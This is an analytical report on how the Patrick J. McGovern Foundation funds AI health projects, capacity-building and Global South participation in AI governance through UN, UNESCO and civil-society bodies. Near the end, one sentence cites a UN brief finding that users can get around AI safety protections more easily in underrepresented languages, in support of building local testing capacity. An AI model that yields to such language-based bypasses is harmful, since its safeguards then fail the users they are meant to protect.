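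### Research and skills that outlast a grant

The $1.42 million for the Science for Africa Foundation in 2023 supported the African part of an international call for research on AI and health. In July 2024, Global Grand Challenges' *Grand Challenges Global Partnership* announced more than 50 awards to researchers in low- and middle-income countries, each for 12 months. The South African Medical Research Council's announcement of the same awards, *Grand Challenges*, puts the total at more than $5 million, or around $100,000 per project. If all the McGovern money went into awards, it would have paid for about 14.

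The projects included work on diagnosis, clinical trials, support for frontline health workers and advice for patients. Government bodies in Brazil, India, Ethiopia and South Africa were among the funders, so the call depended less on rich-country donors than most of the work described here. SAMRC didn't explain in its announcement how the partners chose the winners or say how many people applied. Twelve months is enough to build and try out a prototype, but rarely enough to show that patients are healthier. The fairest way to judge the call is by how many projects found further funding or a hospital willing to use them after the awards ended in 2025.

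Lahore University of Management Sciences received its 2024 grant for Awaaz-e-Sehat, which lets maternal health workers in Pakistan keep electronic records by speaking. This could save workers a lot of typing, but a misheard blood-pressure reading could be dangerous. The university would need to compare the spoken records with ones carefully checked by hand, and measure the time saved. Even if the system doesn't work well, people working in Pakistan will have learned how to build it.

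That is less certain for the Togo Data Lab, because Berkeley received the grant to set it up. An American university can train Togolese analysts well and may have experience that no local institution has yet. The lab will have succeeded if, after Berkeley leaves, Togolese staff run it and the government uses their work.

DataGénero's two grants were for AymurAI, which prepares court data on gender-based violence. AymurAI picks out the relevant facts from court rulings, so people can find patterns across thousands of rulings without reading each one. It also helps court staff remove names before publication. The two tasks need separate accuracy tests because a wrongly recorded fact slightly distorts the statistics, while a missed name could expose a victim. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation says the 2025 grant is for adding "local language models", which probably means models that run on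 a court's own computers so that sensitive files never leave the building.

Even PROMPTS, the largest of these services for which costs are available, depends on donors. Kenyan counties pay about 10% of the cost, according to Mulago, and Jacaranda still does most of the work of running it there. At $2.50 per woman, serving the roughly 700,000 women who use PROMPTS each year costs about $1.75 million. If most of them are in Kenya, the counties would have to pay up to $1.6 million more a year to replace the donors. Jacaranda hopes to reduce the cost to $1.50 per mother in 2026 and eventually to $1, which would make replacing the donors far easier. Ghana's government has committed to paying some of the additional costs, such as helpdesk staff.

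## How does the foundation try to give the Global South a say in AI governance?

The foundation pays for training, research and meetings that help people from the Global South take part in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use AI. This work has helped create new forums for discussing AI, but it has given few people the power to make decisions. Dhar, the foundation's president, helped propose a UN network of AI centres, which now exists, and a global fund for AI, which was still a proposal in mid-2026.

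### The UN advisory body

From 2023 to 2024, Dhar sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of about 40 experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, examined which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, or about 60% of the UN's members, belonged to none. Most of those 118 were in the Global South.

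The advisory body proposed a scientific panel to give every government the same evidence, and a global dialogue where governments could discuss it. Governments then included both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The body also wanted a network of centres to help countries build expertise, and a fund to pay for a minimum of AI capacity everywhere. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member from Senegal, explained the need for the network at a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). He said that when all countries meet, some understand what is going on, while others don't know the trends or the risks.

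The panel, the dialogue and the network all started work in 2026. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February, according to *News and Resources*, a page from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The network launched in Geneva on 5 July, and the dialogue met there over the next two days. The fund has made the least progress. The Secretary-General's 2025 report offered only voluntary ways to pay for it, and in mid-2026 ODET was still publicising his call to create it. The poorest countries therefore have no dependable funding to prepare for the new meetings.

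It is hard to say how much of this is due to Dhar. He was one of many members, and nothing would have happened if governments had ignored the proposals. In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, he counted himself among the people behind "the original idea" of the network. A UN official in the same session traced its start to a call from Saudi Arabia and Kenya, which doesn't rule out Dhar's account.

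### The network of AI centres

In 2025, the foundation gave the UN office $1 million for "institutional blueprints" for AI centres. The United Nations considers a national centre essential for a country with almost no AI capacity. Such a centre would manage shared computing power, lead training, work out what each sector needs and help the country engage with international standards.

The network's members first met in person in Chennai in November 2025. In Dakar two months later, six centres adopted a framework for working together. Each centre lists the services it can offer the others. The members also asked the UN office to draft a guide to help countries without a centre build one. The guide matches the purpose of the McGovern grant so closely that the grant probably pays for it.

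By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), the Chinese member's account of the July launch, gives the membership as 19 countries and organisations. It lists 12 countries and the African Union as signing the framework at the ceremony. Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa and Trinidad and Tobago had nominated institutions earlier but are not on that list, although they may have joined without signing that day.

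HIIG (2026), the Berlin research institute that represents Germany, counted more than 20 countries in the network and described it as in an "early, constitutive phase". Members planned to write courses and share computing power and data. These July accounts are the latest available, so the network's record in late 2026 consists of members, a framework and plans, and it is too early to judge the network by how many centres it has helped build.

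Joining early seems to have helped institutions a good deal in gaining influence over the network. Fudan says that it led the planning of the temporary secretariat and the detailed rules, and that it set up the network jointly with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. China, as an AI superpower, could easily spare the staff, but Senegal also shared the lead and hosted the Dakar meeting without being one.

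The UN office has also produced a separate blueprint for national AI strategies, an interactive platform that takes a government from an initial mandate to a strategy with a budget. The programme in UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* scheduled the blueprint's launch for 21 September, with the prime minister of Lesotho opening the session and Dhar introducing the subject. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint* that Lesotho has become the first country to use it. Lesotho started with computing power because energy and water are scarce there.

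The programme does not connect this blueprint to the foundation's grant, so Lesotho's strategy should not count as a result of the $1 million. Many countries do need such a strategy, however. According to the United Nations, 59% of its members had no national AI strategy in 2024, and neither did 84% of the least developed countries.

### UNESCO's civil society network

The foundation gave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, $1.5 million in 2024. The stated purpose was to advance ethical AI governance through "civil society networks", policy frameworks and knowledge resources. In June 2025 UNESCO launched the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy in Bangkok. (CSO stands for civil society organisation.)

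The grant's purpose and timing fit this network, so it may well have paid for some of it. In the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2024 announcement, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos credits the foundation's "intellectual and financial support" with helping to involve civil society in AI governance. But two members' descriptions of the network, Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO's Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics* and Globethics (2025), don't name a funder.

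The network aims to promote the role of civil society and universities in AI governance and to help them share knowledge. Twelve people lead it. Five work for organisations in Morocco, Mexico, Chile, Egypt and India, and five for organisations in France, Belgium and the United States. The other two represent an international group of research centres and an institute for the Asia-Pacific. This is a fairer balance than in the foundation's own grant list, although sub-Saharan Africa has no obvious representative. One of the 12, Jamila Venturini, co-directs Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group in Chile that the foundation also funds.

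Globethics, a founding member, has been surveying civil society and university networks about what keeps them out of AI governance. Early respondents cited a lack of expertise, money, and awareness of opportunities to take part. Globethics's director thinks these matter more than deliberate exclusion. If he is right, a foundation can help a lot, because grants can pay for staff, training and plane tickets.

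### Regional and national institutions

The University of the West Indies launched its AI Innovation Centre in Trinidad and Tobago on 13 December 2025. UWI St. Augustine's *Unlocking AI* (2025) describes eight research groups, on subjects from electricity grids to chemistry. At the launch, the centre signed agreements with the Caribbean Community's security agency and a development bank. A Caribbean taskforce also published an interim report on harmonising AI policy across the region. Harmonisation could matter more than the research, because a technology company can ignore one small island's rules far more easily than rules shared by a dozen.

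The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation says it advised on the centre's creation. The university's account mentions a speech by Dhar but no advice or money from the foundation, and the foundation's grant lists for 2024 and 2025 include no grant to the university. The only 2025 grant listed as involving the Caribbean was $100,000 to the Popvox Foundation, an American nonprofit, to collect speech in Caribbean dialects. The centre is the kind of institution Dhar wants, but the university deserves most of the credit for it.

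Much less is public about the AI Commons for the Global South. Its subtitle, "Capacity Building for a Shared Future", suggests training and shared resources, but the grant description lists no countries, members or planned products. A commons needs rules about who may use and change what its members share, and the most useful missing detail is who writes them.

In September 2026, the foundation granted $250,000 to New York University for Pathfinders, an initiative on peace and justice at the university's Center on International Cooperation. Pathfinders will spend six months working with a coalition of 19 countries and 24 organisations to write an international framework for using AI in justice systems. It will then work with three governments and local consultants to adapt the framework and prepare pilots. If the six months began with the announcement, the framework should be ready around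 March 2027.

In the announcement by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Dhar says AI is reshaping justice systems "without the communities most affected having a say". The framework, however, is intended for ministers and judges. Its questions will include who else needs to be involved, so defendants and victims will get a say only if their government decides to ask them.

### Civil society and the press

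Lawyers Hub, a legal technology group in Nairobi, received $550,000 over 2024 and 2025 for its Africa AI Policy Lab. The lab's best-documented product is *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024), which credits the foundation's support. It covers AI policy from 2019 to 2024 in three regional blocs in East, Southern and West Africa. Its main argument is that Africa should treat foreign laws as a rough structure and write its own rules, and that it still can because its AI industry is young.

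The report's history isn't always consistent with that advice. Its account of 2021 opens with Build Back Better, an American programme of economic recovery and social spending that had little to do with African regulation. A survey like this is useful to an official starting from nothing, but turning it into a draft law would take more work.

Linda Bonyo, who runs Lawyers Hub, says the foundation helped it connect with policymakers and companies to influence national AI policy. The group has found an audience. TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy* describes a second study, on cooperation between Africa and Europe, which Lawyers Hub wrote with the French development agency and launched at a summit in Nairobi in May 2026. Having such a large new partner suggests the lab could survive without McGovern money. The best evidence of influence would be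 a passage in a law or national strategy that officials took from the group's work.

In Latin America the foundation's 2025 grants had these purposes:

- Derechos Digitales is to expand a regional training programme on AI governance.
- Fundación Karisma, a digital rights group in Colombia, is to launch a coalition on digital welfare, where governments use software to help decide who gets benefits.
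- LAPIN in Brazil is to "amplify indigenous voices" and build skills for AI governance.

Karisma's subject affects people most directly, because a wrong decision by a welfare system can leave a family without money for food. A coalition could compare systems across countries and push for a right of appeal. LAPIN's earlier 2024 grant also concerned indigenous voices, but in global discussions. That work can fairly be judged by whether indigenous groups chose the issues themselves or LAPIN spoke for them.

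These three groups, together with Lawyers Hub and the Open Data Charter, which works on data laws, received a total of $1.32 million in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations in New York alone received $1 million, to give "global policymakers" tools for thinking about the future of AI. Southern influence over the rules therefore does not appear to be the foundation's first priority, though it may have good reasons for the Council grant.

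The press got slightly more, $1.5 million in three grants. The Thomson Reuters Foundation received a grant to help newsrooms adopt AI responsibly. The International Press Institute received $450,000 for a programme for small and medium-sized publishers in Global Majority countries. Bird Story Agency received a grant to train African journalists in AI and produce articles about it.

Only Bird's grant is explicitly for journalism about AI. A newsroom can use AI to transcribe interviews without asking what software the police have bought, so the other two grants will help governance only if their training also covers such questions. The Bird grant also carries a small risk, because a foundation that promotes public uses of AI is paying for news about AI. Readers should be told who paid, and editors should be free to publish stories about projects that failed.

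### Being trained, being consulted and having a vote

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation wants "participation driving development and oversight" of AI. Participation can mean that people learn about AI, that officials ask for their views, or that people can approve or block a decision.

| Initiative | What participants get | Who has the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body | A chance to write recommendations | UN member states |
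| UN network of centres | Training, shared resources and a part in writing the network's rules | Each government, on its own AI policy |
| UNESCO network | Shared knowledge and a platform for advocacy | UNESCO's member states |
| NYU justice framework | Guidance and help with pilots | The three governments |
| Latin American and African policy groups | Training, research and contact with officials | National governments and parliaments |

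Most of the money goes to training and consultation. Training varies a lot in how well it prepares people to govern AI. One of the UN network's Saudi founders told the session in India that 6,000 women from 86 countries had taken his centre's 26-hour online course, and that more than 300 women in Kenya's foreign service had taken a version for public servants. The course, which ends with a Microsoft certificate, should help officials use AI but is unlikely to prepare them to negotiate agreements about it.

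Consultation has reached quite high levels. In July 2026 Raman Jit Singh Chima, who works for the civil society network APC, gave a keynote speech in the governmental part of the UN dialogue (APC 2026). Ministers who hear a good argument may change their minds, but they may also continue with the same policies.

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the Global South has had a majority there for decades and does not need a foundation's help to get one. But the assembly has little power over the countries that build the most advanced AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and that a new Secretary-General might give it low priority. It finds more promise in smaller coalitions that pool computing power or agree on common standards.

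A government's vote is also different from a community's. Dhar talks mainly about communities, but most of the institutions described here answer to states or universities. Two federal universities hold Brazil's seat in the UN network, and an indigenous group that dislikes their plans has no formal way to stop them.

### Did the India summit change anything?

Critics of symbolic participation can point to the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the first in its series in the Global South, where Dhar spoke in support of the UN network. At the first summit, in Britain in 2023, 29 governments backed the declaration. Sixty-one countries signed at the Paris summit in 2025, and 88 signed in New Delhi.

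Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* welcomes the wider group but finds the governance commitments minimal. The declaration is a non-binding statement of values, its seven initiatives are voluntary, and it includes little on how countries without computing power or capital will get them. Governments formed no new coalition, whereas the Paris summit produced one on AI and the environment. Investors pledged about $250 billion for infrastructure and research, so on this view companies, rather than governments, decided where the money would go.

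This criticism is largely right about the summit, but it is weaker evidence about the Global South than it first seems. The British and Paris declarations weren't binding either, so rich countries did not get a stronger agreement by keeping the group small. The more serious complaint, from Research ICT Africa, is that global safety talks concentrate on the most advanced models and neglect harms already common in its region, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. Even with an equal vote, countries that join after others have set the agenda can end up discussing other countries' problems.

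The foundation's best defence is that skilled institutions have to come first. At the summit, Dhar argued that countries need the "muscle memory" of working together, which comes from practice rather than another written framework. Good evidence supports part of this argument. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by the UN scientific panel, reports that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can sometimes get around safety protections more easily in them. Countries can test this for themselves if native speakers help write the tests. Regulators who can't run such tests have to rely on the company's claims, even if they have a vote.

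But the argument includes no date or standard for when a country has learned enough. Legislators in Europe and the United States did not have to show that they understood AI before regulating it. The UN network is evidence that people can learn and decide at the same time, since six centres adopted its framework while several were still building their skills.

The foundation controls its own budget, so it could let a panel of people from the Global South award a tenth of the roughly $21 million it spends on the region each year. That would pay for about eight grants of the size local organisations usually receive. The foundation cannot give Lesotho a veto over American AI companies, and it would be unfair to expect it to.
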